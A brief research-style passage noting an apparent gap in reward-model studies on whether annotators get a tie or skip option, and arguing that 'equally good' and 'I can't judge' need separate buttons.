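No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared reward models trained on the same response pairs, labelled by annotators with and without a tie or skip option. Such an experiment would need separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge", because the two answers should be treated differently in training.
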